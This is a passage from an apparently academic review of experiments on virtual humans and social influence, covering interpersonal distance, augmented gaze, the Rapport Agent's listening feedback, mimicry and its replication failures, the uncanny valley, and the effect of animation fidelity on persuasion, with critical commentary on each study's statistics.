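Physiological measures can help distinguish the two. In *Socially Anxious and Confident Men Interact with a Forward Virtual Woman*, Pan, Gillies and colleagues (2012) recorded skin conductance and heartbeat while men talked to a life-sized character called Christina. The men stood in a small room with projection screens for walls and wore glasses that made the images three-dimensional. Of 153 people who answered a questionnaire about anxiety around the opposite sex, the researchers recruited 18 men from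 the confident end and 18 from the anxious end.

Each man spent two and a half minutes alone in a virtual bar with music playing. Five characters then appeared, and Christina looked at him, walked over to about a metre away and introduced herself. She asked about his work and the London weather. Then she moved to half a metre away, told him he looked very nice, asked whether he was single and suggested meeting again. She nodded and smiled while he spoke. A hidden operator listened and chose her replies from about 60 recordings to fit what he said.

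The physiological signs of stress appeared mostly at the start:

- Brief rises in skin conductance became more frequent when she first approached.
- Heart rate was higher during the approach than in any other phase.
- The time between heartbeats varied less during the approach than later on, and low variation of this kind usually accompanies mental stress.

None of these measures showed a significant new rise in stress when Christina moved to half a metre away, even though this was well inside the distance that strangers normally keep. The confident and anxious men did not differ significantly on any measure.

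The men reacted to Christina's arrival, but these results don't show which part of it they reacted to, because she appeared with four other characters after a long period when nothing happened. Having to talk is an unlikely explanation, since the men kept talking while their heart rates fell. The lack of a second rise is harder to interpret, because Christina became more personal at the same time as she came closer, and by then the men had had time to get used to her. Also, only 27 men had usable skin conductance recordings, too few to rule out a modest increase.

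Pan and colleagues interpret the results using the threshold model but acknowledge that they did not design the study to test it. They argue that Christina behaved much more realistically than she looked. However, every participant met the same responsive Christina. To find out whether her behaviour mattered, the researchers would have needed a second version who looked past the men or replied at the wrong moments.

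The study did vary the gaze of the four characters in the background, who kept glancing over at about half the men during the conversation. The glances had no significant effect on any physiological measure, perhaps because many of the men barely noticed them. The men the characters had glanced at gave a median answer of only 3 out of 7 when asked how aware they were of being watched.

Most men said in questionnaires that they had found themselves behaving as if Christina were real while knowing that she was not, and one told her that he was married. But they did not clearly rate their emotions as similar to those they would have had with a real woman. The threshold model would predict this difference between automatic and emotional responses.

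The anxious men also reported about one point less anxiety on a seven-point scale after the conversation than before it, and Pan and colleagues suggest that the men were relieved that it was going well. But the first questionnaire asked about women in general and the second asked about Christina. The men may have been less anxious with her because a virtual woman is less intimidating than a real one, which would suggest that she did not seem much like a person. That would not make her less useful in therapy, where a milder version of the feared situation can be a good place to start.

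### Person or obstacle?

People might keep away from a virtual human only because they are cautious about a large object that seems to be watching. The pylon comparison was meant to rule out size as the explanation, but Iachini and colleagues, using a different method, found the opposite in a 2014 experiment summarised by Hecht and colleagues. People kept farther from a plain cylinder than from a virtual man or woman, and about as far from a robot as from the man.

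Hecht and colleagues found something similar outside virtual reality. They recruited 66 people in pairs of similar height and had each one walk up to the other, and to a mannequin, from eight directions. The mannequin was a tripod draped in a grey coat, with a bald styrofoam head and glass eyes. Participants stopped where they would feel most comfortable asking for directions, and the researchers measured the gap with a laser. Approaching from the front, people stopped an average of 1.00 metre from a person and 1.24 metres from the mannequin. They kept farther from the mannequin even though it was less human, so greater distance does not always mean a stronger social response.

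The difference probably comes from the task. Someone who wants directions has a reason to stand near a person but not near a mannequin. Unease may add to the effect, as people who disliked the mannequin stood farther from it. The directions task measures the distance people prefer for a conversation. In the shirt-reading task, participants had to approach both the figure and the pylon, so the distance showed how much they held back when they had to come close. A result from one task therefore can't simply count as a failed replication of the other.

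In a second experiment, Hecht and colleagues used virtual characters on a large screen and found similar distances. It made no difference whether participants approached the character, the character approached them, or they adjusted the gap between two characters as observers. The last result can't be a reaction to looming, because neither character was approaching the participant. It looks more like social knowledge of how far apart strangers ought to stand, which people can apply without feeling that anyone is there.

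The shape of the space people leave around a virtual human is also an unreliable sign of a social response. The Santa Barbara group noted that people left more room in front of a virtual human than behind it, as they typically do with real people. But Hecht and colleagues found that the space around real people was roughly circular. The extra room in front could also have a non-social cause, since people would stop sooner if a figure seemed nearer when it faced them.

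Comparing two kinds of gaze avoids most of these problems because the body and the task stay the same, but it cannot show whether the watcher has to resemble a person. A security camera that turns to follow someone across a room can also be unsettling. A useful control would be a faceless object that turned to track participants exactly as the figure's head did. If people kept just as far from the object as from the figure, movement that responds to the participant would be enough to explain the effect. If they went closer to the object, the face and eyes would matter too. The experiment with participants' own faces suggests that they do, since both agents watched people in the same way but people kept their distance from only one.

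Even if standing back from an agent is a social response, it is a limited form of influence. Bailenson and colleagues define social influence as the degree to which people behave as if an agent were a real human being, and by that definition standing back counts as social influence. But a person can keep their distance from a stranger and still ignore everything the stranger says.

### A speaker who looks at everyone

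Experiments on gaze between people's avatars come closer to testing persuasion. Bailenson, Beall and Blascovich (2002) had people play a game together in virtual reality. Some saw avatars that reproduced each other's head movements, some saw avatars with still heads, and others only heard each other's voices. Those who could see head movements reported more co-presence, liked each other more and looked at each other's heads more. They also spent less of the game talking, perhaps because head movements replaced some of what they would otherwise have said.

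In virtual reality, software can also change where a speaker appears to look. The computer draws the scene separately for each listener, so it can show each of them a speaker who looks only at them. Researchers call this augmented gaze, or non-zero-sum gaze. In a physical room, by contrast, a speaker who looks at one listener 60% of the time can look at another for at most 40%.

Beall, Bailenson and colleagues (2003), in *Non-Zero-Sum Gaze in Immersive Virtual Environments*, tested non-zero-sum gaze on 54 listeners in pairs. An experimenter in another room read each pair two passages, trying to be as persuasive as possible. A third of the pairs saw the experimenter's real head movements, and another third saw an avatar that looked at each of them the whole time. For the rest, the avatar looked down only at its own screen. The experimenters did not know which version their listeners saw.

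To produce the augmented avatar's constant gaze, the software shrank the experimenter's head movements to a twentieth of their size, so that a 40-degree turn became a 2-degree one, and centred them on the listener. The avatar that looked at its screen had the same shrunken movements, so comparing it with the augmented avatar isolates the direction of gaze. The natural avatar also moved its head much more, so comparing it with the augmented avatar does not isolate the direction of gaze.

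Listeners did not notice anything wrong, and even those who received no gaze estimated that the speaker had looked at them some of the time. Their own behaviour did change, and their tendency to look at the speaker more than at the other listener was greatest with augmented gaze. Beall and colleagues found no clear pattern in how far listeners agreed with the passages or how much they remembered, and suggested that the study may have been too small. Two groups of 18 have to differ by nearly 0.7 standard deviations to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on persuasion.

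A second experiment did find an effect on agreement, though apparently only in women. In *Transformed social interaction, augmented gaze, and social influence in immersive virtual environments* (Bailenson, Beall and colleagues, 2005), a presenter again read a persuasive passage to two listeners. Women agreed with it more under augmented gaze than under the other kinds of gaze. Men remembered more of the passage than women did.

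Bailenson and Beall (2006) later reviewed both experiments in *Transformed Social Interaction* and reported that augmented gaze increased persuasion, more so in women than in men. However, the original report of the first experiment found no clear pattern in persuasion, so the evidence that augmented gaze persuades people comes mainly from the second. The 2001 distance study offers some support, since women were also the ones who responded to gaze there, but it came from the same lab and measured a different outcome.

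If augmented gaze does make a speaker more persuasive, the threshold model does little to explain why. The listeners knew that a person was speaking to them, so according to the model the speaker could already influence them, however the avatar behaved. Greater realism can't be the reason either, since people don't normally look at one listener for an entire speech. The extra gaze may have worked by holding attention, as it did in the first experiment, or by making each listener feel singled out.

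## Listening signals and mimicry

In the augmented gaze experiments, the participants only listened. Most conversations also require people to talk, and a good listener helps the speaker by nodding, murmuring or shifting posture at the right moments. Linguists call these signals backchannels. When backchannels go well, people often report rapport, a feeling of being in step with each other. A virtual human can produce backchannels without understanding the conversation, so they are a good way to test how much of a character's influence depends on timing.

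### How the Rapport Agent works

Much of the evidence comes from the Rapport Agent, a virtual listener that Gratch, Okhmatovskaia and colleagues (2006) describe in *Virtual Rapport*. A person sits in front of a monitor showing a life-sized head and tells it a story. The agent never speaks. While the person talks, its software keeps repeating four steps:

1. A stereo camera tracks the position and angle of the speaker's head. From these, the software estimates which way the speaker is looking and leaning, and whether they are nodding or shaking their head.
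2. A microphone picks up the voice. The software estimates its pitch every 20 milliseconds, classes its loudness as silent, normal or loud, and looks for changes in the voice that usually prompt a listener to respond.
3. A set of rules selects a response.
4. A game engine animates the response on the monitor.

The basic rules are simple:

| What the speaker does | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Lowers their pitch | Nods |
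| Gets louder | Nods |
| Stumbles over words | Shifts its posture or gaze |
| Shifts posture | Copies the shift |
| Looks away | Copies the look |
| Nods or shakes their head | Copies the movement |

An earlier version always gave the same response to the same signal, which made it seem robotic. The Rapport Agent therefore chooses its responses partly at random and takes into account what it is already doing. For example, when the speaker's voice invites a response and the agent is looking straight ahead, the rules might make it nod with a probability of 0.6 or look up with a probability of 0.2.

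The software analyses how the speaker sounds but not what the words mean, so the agent would respond in the same way to nonsense read out with the same intonation and head movements. The agent also has no facial expressions, so it gives feedback only through head movements and changes of posture.

### Does the timing matter?

In the first experiment, 28 employees of the researchers' institute watched a Sylvester and Tweety cartoon and then described it. The researchers told them that the head on the monitor reproduced the movements of another participant, who was sitting behind a partition. In fact, the Rapport Agent controlled the head for 16 speakers, and a random script controlled it for the other 12.

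People talked to the responsive agent for a median of 189 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for the scripted one. They also spoke more fluently, with an "um", a stutter or a similar disfluency about once every eight seconds instead of once every five. Two people who had the scripted agent said they had kept their stories short because it seemed uninterested. Some of those with the responsive agent asked whether it was following and waited for a nod before going on. Others found it distracting and tried not to look at it.

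The scripted listener never nodded or shook its head, so these results do not show that timing was responsible. Nods at random moments might have worked just as well, and only a comparison with the same feedback at the wrong times could rule this out. The comparison also matters in practice, because an agent that nods at random needs no camera or microphone.

Gratch, Wang and colleagues (2007) made this comparison in *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents*. Their speakers retold the events of a training video about sexual harassment. For 24 of them, the Rapport Agent responded as usual. Another 24 saw a recording of the movements the agent had made for an earlier speaker. The recording looped if they talked for longer than it lasted. To compare the two kinds of feedback, the researchers matched 12 speakers who had seen a recording with the 12 for whom the agent had made those movements.

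| Average per speaker | Well-timed feedback | Replayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 299 | 459 |
| Pause fillers such as "um" | 8.0 | 15.8 |
| Pause fillers per minute | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| All disfluencies | 11.8 | 22.2 |

Three of the four differences were statistically significant, and the difference in word count was borderline. Part of the gap in disfluencies is because people who talk more have more chances to stumble. Dividing average disfluencies by average word count gives about 3.9 per hundred words with well-timed feedback and 4.8 with replayed feedback, a much smaller difference than in the raw counts.

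Gratch and colleagues describe this as the first experimental evidence that an agent's feedback has to be contingent to create rapport, but the evidence is rather weak. They tested about twenty measures and did not correct for the number of tests. No measure differed significantly between the full groups of 24, in which speakers with well-timed feedback averaged 13.1 pause fillers and those with replayed feedback averaged 14.0. The 12 matched speakers with well-timed feedback averaged only 8.0 fillers, so the other 12 in that group must have averaged about 18. Speakers evidently vary so much that the choice of which ones to match could have produced most of the difference.

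The word counts are also hard to interpret. In the cartoon experiment, the researchers took longer stories as a sign of engagement, but here speakers said more when the feedback was badly timed. An attentive listener may encourage someone to elaborate on a funny story, while a confusing listener may make a speaker repeat things in case they were not understood. If either more or fewer words can count as evidence of rapport, researchers need to say in advance which they expect. Disfluency is a better measure because it was lower with the responsive agent in both experiments.

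Ratings of rapport barely differed between the two agents. On a scale from 0 to 8, speakers gave the responsive agent an average of 5.0 and the replayed one 4.8. Another group, who spoke face to face with a human listener, gave 5.5, which was not significantly higher than the responsive agent's rating, though they did find the human more trustworthy. If timing does affect fluency, it can apparently do so without changing speakers' opinion of the listener much.

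The researchers also included a virtual human that reproduced, in real time, the head movements and posture of a real person listening to the speaker. Speakers felt less rapport with this character than with a listener they met face to face, and found it more distracting than the Rapport Agent, which followed a handful of rules. This was probably because human listeners give much of their feedback through facial expressions, which the system did not reproduce. Tracking errors may also have contributed. Accurately reproducing part of what a person does can be less effective than using simple rules that always produce a visible response.

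Everyone who spoke to a virtual human in these experiments thought that a person controlled it. According to the threshold model, even crude behaviour is enough for influence when people believe this, so the model gives little reason to expect timing to matter. However, a real person who nodded at the wrong moments would probably make a speaker stumble too. Less fluent speech therefore does not show that speakers had stopped treating the listener as a person, and the result is weak evidence against the model. Von der Pütten and colleagues later used the Rapport Agent to test the two theories directly.

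Better feedback seems to produce larger effects. *Virtual Rapport 2.0* presents a later agent that predicted more precisely when to respond and moved more naturally than the original, and people felt much stronger rapport with it. Timing and naturalness improved together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. In *Nonverbal Communication in Virtual Reality*, Aburumman, Gillies and colleagues gave a virtual human both fast nods and nods that copied the participant's, and found that naturalistic nodding improved the interaction.

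### Shy speakers and badly timed feedback

Mistimed nods may bother some people more than others. Kang, Gratch and colleagues examined this in *Does the Contingency of Agents’ Nonverbal Feedback Affect Users’ Social Anxiety?* (2008), using a shyness questionnaire that speakers had completed beforehand. The data almost certainly come from the same sessions as the 2007 experiment, since the participants, conditions and video match so closely.

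Among speakers who saw replayed feedback, shyer people thought they had told the story worse, felt more embarrassed and reported less rapport. The links with performance and embarrassment were strong. After Kang and colleagues controlled for general self-consciousness, a speaker one standard deviation shyer than another rated their own performance about 0.67 standard deviations lower. Shyness was not significantly related to any of the three ratings when the agent's feedback was well timed, when a person's movements controlled the character, or when the listener was there in person.

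This is plausible, since a nod at an odd moment is ambiguous and a shy person may be quicker to take it as a bad sign. But finding a significant link in one group and not in another does not show that the groups differ. The researchers would have needed to test the difference between the links directly. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate link with shyness in the other groups. The speakers also rated their own performance, so the shy ones may have told the story well but felt that they had not.

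Shyer people also trusted the listener less when they spoke face to face, but not when they spoke to a virtual human. Kang and colleagues suggest that virtual humans could therefore help people train social skills. These speakers thought a person was watching them through the character, so the benefit might come from not having to look at that person. If so, an ordinary phone call might provide it too.

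### Does interactivity persuade?

Skalski and Tamborini (2007), in *The Role of Social Presence in Interactive Agent-Based Persuasion*, tested whether an agent is more persuasive when it responds to people, and tried to trace how. They showed 125 students a life-sized virtual woman called Cardia, who explained why they should pay attention to their blood pressure. The students knew she was an agent.

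Half the students chose the order of Cardia's five topics by telling her which they wanted to hear next. She also asked them to repeat one choice, as though she had misheard. A hidden operator selected her replies. The other students heard the same information without choosing the order. Within each group, some students saw an attractive Cardia and the others saw an unattractive one. Afterwards, the students completed questionnaires and could sign up for a real blood pressure test.

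Skalski and Tamborini expected interactivity to increase social presence, presence to make people think harder about the message, and this thinking to improve their attitude towards looking after their blood pressure. They tested the idea with a path model, a set of regressions arranged in a chain. Each link has a coefficient that estimates how many standard deviations one variable changes when the variable before it changes by one. With all 125 students in the model, the main links were:

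| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Interactive version → feeling that Cardia was interactive | 0.54 |
| Feeling that Cardia was interactive → social presence | 0.71 |
| Social presence → thinking about the message | 0.32 |
| Thinking about the message → attitude | 0.29 |

Each of these links was statistically significant, and Skalski and Tamborini conclude that interactivity can shape persuasion through presence. But an effect shrinks as it passes along a chain. Multiplying the coefficients gives the effect of interactivity on attitude by this route:

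0.54 × 0.71 × 0.32 × 0.29 ≈ 0.04

In the model's other route, presence leads to favourable thoughts about Cardia, which improve the attitude. This route adds about 0.02, although its last link was not significant. The total is close to the simple correlation of 0.07 between the interactive version and attitude. With 125 people, a correlation needs to be about 0.18 to be distinguishable from zero, so the students who interacted with Cardia did not have detectably better attitudes than those who only listened. One reason may be that most students already thought blood pressure was important, which left little room for improvement.

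A path model can show whether a set of correlations is compatible with a proposed chain of causes, but not that the causes run in that direction. Skalski and Tamborini randomly assigned the version of Cardia, so differences between the versions can be attributed to interactivity. They did not assign anyone to feel more presence or to think harder. Students who were paying close attention might have felt more strongly that Cardia was there, in which case thinking would have increased presence rather than the reverse, and the correlation would be the same.

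The good statistical fit they report does not show that the model is right either. Their coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.16 between presence and attitude, while the actual correlation was 0.02. In a sample of 125, a gap of that size can easily be chance, so the fit test does not reject the model. A better test would disrupt a middle step in the model, for instance by giving half the students a distracting task that prevented them from thinking about the message. If the model is right, this should reduce any advantage of the interactive version, but researchers would first need an interactive version that had an advantage.

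The results for the students' behaviour were similar. Of the 125 students, 52 signed up for the test, and interactivity made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.04). In the regression, only favourable thoughts about the message significantly predicted signing up. The attractive Cardia had a small but significant simple correlation with signing up (0.19), equivalent to a gap of roughly 19 percentage points. This is one correlation among many, but it suggests that a virtual human's appearance can sometimes matter more than its behaviour, at least when that behaviour is only letting people choose the order of topics.

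### Copying people's movements

The Rapport Agent copies some of a speaker's movements, and copying may have effects of its own. People in conversation often copy each other's gestures and postures without noticing. In a 1999 experiment by Chartrand and Bargh, a member of the research team talked to participants and copied some of their movements. These participants liked their conversation partner more than participants who were not copied did, a result known as the chameleon effect.

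Human copiers are hard to control because they always know whether they are supposed to be copying, and may smile more or speak more warmly when they are (Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton, 2023, *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated*). Software can copy movements without changing anything else.

Bailenson and Yee (2005) tested mimicry by a virtual agent in *Digital Chameleons*. Each participant wore a headset and watched an agent, shown from the shoulders up, argue for a policy. For some participants, the agent's head repeated their own head movements four seconds later. For the rest, it repeated movements recorded from another participant, so both groups saw natural human motion. The agent that mimicked participants' own movements was more persuasive and received more favourable ratings.

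*Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005) reports that the 69 students in Bailenson and Yee's study heard an agent speak for 195 seconds about a proposed campus security policy. The agent mimicked only about half of them. Eight students, nearly a quarter of those who were mimicked, noticed the copying, and Bailenson and Yee left them out of the analysis.

Excluding the students who noticed the copying made the two groups less comparable. These students were probably among the more observant or sceptical, and similar students in the other group stayed in because they had nothing to notice. Some of the difference in persuasion might therefore come from the exclusions. Students with the copying agent also tended to keep it in view, while some of the others turned away from theirs at times. The students who were copied may have been more persuaded simply because they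 paid more attention.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Hale and Hamilton (2016) ran two stricter tests in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*. Participants sat at a desk opposite a life-sized agent on a projector screen, and the two took turns describing photographs. One agent mirrored the participant's head and torso movements after a delay, while another moved naturally without copying. Every participant met both kinds of agent, so excluding those who noticed the copying still left the same people in both conditions.

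In their first study, the 50 participants who had not noticed the copying felt more rapport with the agent that copied them, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Copying had no significant effect on trust, how similar they felt to the agent or how smooth they found the conversation. Whether the agent copied them after one second or three made no significant difference to rapport.

Hale and Hamilton then registered their method and analysis in advance and tried to repeat the finding with 40 new participants and a three-second delay. They calculated that this sample had a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. This time, copying did not significantly affect liking, rapport or trust. They also added a behavioural test in which participants navigated a virtual maze and could take advice from the agents. Participants followed advice 63% of the time from agents that had copied them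 and 62.5% of the time from agents that had not.

The two studies' evidence on rapport roughly cancels out. In Bayesian analyses, the first study's results were about three times as likely if copying had an effect, while the second study's were nearly four times as likely if it had none. Hale and Hamilton trust the second study more because the first was exploratory and left them more freedom in the analysis. They conclude that the original effect may have been a false positive.

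Other studies have also had mixed results. Hale and Hamilton describe an experiment by Verberne and colleagues in which copying increased liking and trust for one virtual character but not for another. In a study by Vrijsen and colleagues, women without social anxiety rated an agent that copied them somewhat more favourably, but the difference fell just short of significance. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Burleson, who found no significant effect from similar mirroring.

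Copying may affect how people move more reliably than how they rate the experience. In *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent* (2018), an experiment on people with and without schizophrenia, both groups moved their left forearm over a range about 40% larger when the agent copied them. Copying affected answers to only one of three questions about comfort, and it made participants no more willing to meet the agent again.

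Hale and Hamilton acknowledge that their agents may have lacked something that makes copying effective between people, such as nodding or richer facial expressions. Perhaps copying strengthens a friendly impression that other signals have already created. This would explain why human copiers seem to have larger effects, but so would the fact that human copiers know which condition they are in. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding smiles and nods to both the copying agent and its control, then checking whether copying made a difference.

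### When people notice

Whether people notice an agent copying them depends partly on the delay. In Hale and Hamilton's first study, 11 of 36 people noticed when the agent copied them after one second, but only one of 26 did when it waited three seconds. In the second study, 8 of 48 noticed at three seconds, so even this delay does not reliably prevent detection.

Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting digital chameleons*, found that people were more likely to notice an agent copying their head movements when it mirrored them than when it copied them without mirroring or on a different axis, for example by nodding when they turned their heads.

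Copying generally works less well when people notice it. Wicher and colleagues conclude from their review that people dislike those they catch copying them, and that there may be a "sweet spot" between too much copying and too little. Most experiments can't show how much noticing reduces liking, because the researchers exclude everyone who notices. Excluding them is reasonable for studying unconscious mimicry, but it overstates what a copying agent would achieve in practice. For example, if copying raised liking by 0.4 standard deviations among the three-quarters of people who didn't notice and lowered it by the same amount among the quarter who did, the average gain would be only 0.2.

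Copying can also affect whether people think they are interacting with a human or a computer. In another experiment in the 2008 paper, pairs of people tried to tell each other apart from a computer agent using only movements along a single dimension. When the agent copied a participant's movements after a delay, the participant did worse than chance at picking out the human, because people tended to mistake the copy for the other person. With little other information, they apparently treated responsiveness as a sign of a human. An agent's timing may therefore change perceived agency, which the threshold model treats as separate from behavioural realism.

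### Copying or just responding?

Copying itself may not have caused the effects in these experiments. A copying agent moves in the same way as the participant, but it also moves in response to the participant. The usual control, a recording of someone else's movements, removes both the similarity and the responsiveness. If people prefer the copying agent, they may simply prefer one that responds to them.

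Wicher and colleagues cite studies in which responding to a person's movement seemed to be enough to increase liking, even when the response was a different movement. One possible explanation is that people like partners whose behaviour they can predict. Wicher and colleagues favour a social learning explanation, in which people form an impression of someone and revise it according to how that person responds to them.

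A cleaner experiment would use three agents. One would copy each of the participant's movements after three seconds, another would make a different movement after the same delay, and a third would replay a recording. If the first two had the same effect, timing would be enough to produce it. If only the copying agent had an effect, the resemblance would matter too.

Neither kind of agent needs to understand the person it interacts with. Bailenson and Yee's software applied one fixed operation to every head movement, whether the person was nodding in agreement or stretching their neck. The Rapport Agent is only a little more selective. If such agents influence people, their timing is enough to do it. So far, the evidence for this influence is better for how people speak and move than for what they believe. The evidence for persuasion depends heavily on one experiment from 2005, and Hale and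 Hamilton found no sign that an agent's copying made people more likely to take its advice.

Well-timed signals are also only part of listening. Gratch and colleagues distinguish generic feedback, which only encourages the speaker to carry on, from feedback about the content. They cite research by Bavelas and colleagues in which people telling emotional stories about their own lives expected listeners to react to the key events, and found it hard to tell the story well without that reaction. A virtual listener that nods when the speaker's pitch drops does not provide this kind of reaction, such as looking shocked at a car crash.

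## Movement, voice and their match with appearance

A character's well-timed look of shock may still be unconvincing if its eyebrows do not move or its head jerks from one position to the next. Animators and speech engineers try to prevent this by increasing fidelity, or how closely a character's movements and voice match a real person's. It is unclear whether higher fidelity makes characters more influential. The effect may also depend on the character's appearance, since movement that suits a photorealistic woman could seem odd on a cartoon cat.

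### Crossing appearance with behaviour

To separate the effects of appearance and behaviour, researchers have to vary both in the same experiment. Bailenson, Swinth and colleagues (2005) did this with agents in immersive virtual reality in *The independent and interactive effects of embodied agent appearance and behavior*. They measured co-presence through questionnaires, a cognitive measure and participants' behaviour. Co-presence was lowest when an agent's appearance was much more or much less realistic than its behaviour.

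If Bailenson and colleagues are right, improving only a character's looks or only its behaviour can backfire. A photorealistic figure that stands frozen and a cartoon that nods at the right moments are both mismatched, so either might feel less present than a character whose looks and behaviour are equally crude. But their results also changed with how they defined and measured co-presence, so a mismatch may not lower co-presence on every measure.

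People do not always disclose more about themselves when they feel more co-presence. Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2006) had people communicate in several ways, including by videoconference and through an abstract avatar, a rectangular shape that changed with their facial expressions. People felt the least co-presence with the abstract shape and found it hardest to convey and recognise emotions through it. But they disclosed the least by video, perhaps because their partner could see their face.

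### The uncanny valley

The best-known theory of how realism can backfire is the uncanny valley, which the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. As Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021) explain in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley’s Independent and Dependent Variables*, Mori suggested that people at first feel more affinity for an object as it becomes more humanlike, but then affinity drops sharply and the object seems cold and eerie. Affinity recovers as the object becomes almost indistinguishable from a person. The valley is the dip that this drop and recovery form on a graph.

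In another version of the theory, the eeriness comes from a mismatch between human and nonhuman features. A moderately humanlike robot would then not have to be eerie, as long as all its features were about equally humanlike. Lifelike skin around glassy eyes would be eerie because the eyes look less human than the skin.

The two versions suggest different remedies. On Mori's curve, an eerie character needs to become either more humanlike overall or less so. If the problem is a mismatch, a designer can also fix it by making the most realistic feature less realistic.

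There is good evidence that some humanlike characters disturb people. Diel and colleagues pooled 247 effects from 72 studies and found a large average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. The effect was largest, at 1.46, when researchers distorted faces. A 2011 experiment by Mitchell and colleagues also provides direct evidence that a mismatch between voice and appearance disturbs people. Participants found a robot with a human voice and a human with a synthetic voice eerier than the same figures with matching voices.

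A large average effect does not establish Mori's curve, though, because people may dislike a distorted face more than an intact one even if affinity otherwise rises steadily with human likeness. To show a valley, a study must compare at least three levels of likeness and find that people like a middle one least. Some studies have found this pattern, but Diel and colleagues also cite one in which affinity increased with likeness and others in which people responded to androids much as they did to humans.

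Better graphics may also have made some characters realistic enough to get past the uncanny valley. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of virtual avatar appearance realism on perceptual interaction experience*, pooled 13 studies with 2,343 participants and sorted the characters into high, medium and low realism. They used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two levels indirectly through a third. For example, it can estimate the difference between high and low realism by combining studies that compare each with medium.

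People found highly realistic characters more attractive than those with medium or low realism, and more trustworthy than those with low realism, though the difference in trust was only just significant (p = 0.046). Characters with medium realism ranked as the eeriest, as Mori's curve would predict. However, only five studies measured eeriness and none of the differences between levels was significant, so chance could explain the order. Tao and colleagues analysed only ratings, so their results do not show whether people would act on the greater trust.

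### Testing appearance and animation together

*Effect of Appearance and Animation Realism* (Amadou, Haque and Yumak, 2023) tested whether good animation matters more on a realistic face. 62 people watched videos of Kioko, a ready-made virtual woman, speaking in neutral, happy, angry and sad scenes. Half saw a photorealistic Kioko and half saw a less detailed one. Everyone saw her with full facial movement, without eyebrow movement, and without any movement in the upper half of her face.

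The photorealistic version raised social presence by about half a standard deviation, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). Freezing the upper face made Kioko seem less attractive and her behaviour less realistic. Better animation did not significantly raise social presence, although Amadou and colleagues write in their abstract that it did.

They found no interaction between appearance and animation. The mismatch theory predicts one, because a frozen brow should do more damage on a photorealistic face. This is only weak evidence against the theory. Participants did not rate the photorealistic Kioko as looking significantly more realistic than the other version, so the two may have been too similar to create different degrees of mismatch. With 31 people seeing each version, the study could also have missed a moderate interaction.

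### Mismatched faces and voices

Mismatch is easier to create with a voice, because a designer can give any face any voice. Gong and Nass (2007), in *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*, combined either a real man's face or an obviously computer-generated one with either a real man's voice or a synthetic one. An actor learned to move his lips in time with the synthetic voice so that all four combinations looked well synchronised.

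Eighty students each answered nine personal questions from one of these interviewers, such as what they felt most guilty about. They typed their answers, and the researchers counted the words. The averages below combine the results for men and women.

| Interviewer | Words per answer | Trust rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Human face, human voice | 17.7 | 4.96 |
| Human face, synthetic voice | 11.2 | 4.35 |
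| Synthetic face, human voice | 9.0 | 4.30 |
| Synthetic face, synthetic voice | 11.3 | 4.96 |

The trust ratings fit the mismatch theory well. Students trusted the fully synthetic interviewer as much as the fully human one, and trusted both mixed interviewers less.

Gong and Nass conclude that mismatch also reduced disclosure, but the word counts support this less clearly. The interaction is (17.7 − 11.2) − (9.0 − 11.3) = 8.8 words, and about three-quarters of it comes from the difference between the two interviewers with a human face. When the face was synthetic, replacing the human voice with a matching synthetic one added only 2.3 words, which could easily be chance given how much the students varied. The fully synthetic interviewer also got about as many words as the mismatched one with a human face and a synthetic voice. An equally good explanation is that students disclosed more when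 both the face and the voice were human.

The students rated the fully synthetic interviewer as trustworthy as the human one, but wrote about a third less when answering it. They disclosed the most to the fully human interviewer, whereas participants in the 2006 experiment disclosed the least over videoconferencing. The results may differ because nobody was watching these students, who were typing answers to what they thought was a prototype interviewing system.

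In a second experiment, Gong and Nass gave another 80 people a task that depended on understanding what the character said. The clarity of the voice mattered more for comprehension than whether it matched the face. Lowering the quality of a voice to suit a synthetic face could therefore be a mistake if people need to follow instructions.

### Does better movement persuade?

Few researchers have tested whether the quality of a character's movement changes decisions. In a 2010 experiment by MacDorman and colleagues, a woman presented participants with an ethical dilemma. She was either real or computer-generated, and her movements were either fluid or jerky. Men were more likely to decide against her when she was computer-generated and moved jerkily, but women's decisions did not differ significantly between versions. Poor fidelity can apparently reduce a character's influence, at least when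 it affects both appearance and movement.

A larger experiment found that less movement can be more persuasive. In *Navigating the Combinatorics of Virtual Agent Design Space to Maximize Persuasion*, Parmar, Ólafsson and colleagues (2020) created a virtual counsellor who encouraged people to appoint a health care proxy, someone who makes medical decisions for them if they can't. The 305 participants talked to her online for about ten minutes, choosing their replies from a menu.

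The researchers filmed a real counsellor performing the script and used the film to create three levels of animation. At the lowest level, only the animated counsellor's lips moved. At the next, software chose gestures from a small library. At the highest, an animator copied the real counsellor's movements by hand. The animated counsellor had either a recorded human voice or a synthetic one, and either realistic or cartoon-like shading. She asked participants at the beginning and end to rate their commitment to getting a proxy on a ten-point scale.

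| Average | Lips only | Library gestures | Hand-animated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of animation quality | 2.91 | 3.52 | 4.18 |
| Satisfaction with the counsellor | 4.44 | 4.96 | 5.08 |
| Change in commitment | +1.35 | −0.04 | +0.41 |

People were less satisfied with the still counsellor, but she persuaded them most. She was about 0.7 standard deviations more persuasive than the version with library gestures and 0.45 more than the hand-animated one. Parmar and colleagues suggest that gestures distracted people from the information, and that hand-made gestures distracted them less because they looked more natural. This is plausible, but they did not test how much of the counsellor's advice participants had taken in, which would have helped to check it.

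There are also reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Participants started with an average commitment of 7.35 out of 10, so a group that happened to start lower would have had more room to rise, and the paper does not give starting averages for each group. The reported statistics also imply that the analysis of persuasion left out about 70 of the 305 participants, and the paper does not explain why. In an experiment by Guadagno and colleagues, by contrast, virtual humans with more natural behaviour were more influential.

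Movement may help more when it conveys information, such as how ill a patient is, than when a counsellor explains a legal document, which she can do without moving her hands. Parmar and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which a system taught nurses to recognise when a patient was getting worse. The nurses had a stronger emotional response to the virtual patient when it was animated.

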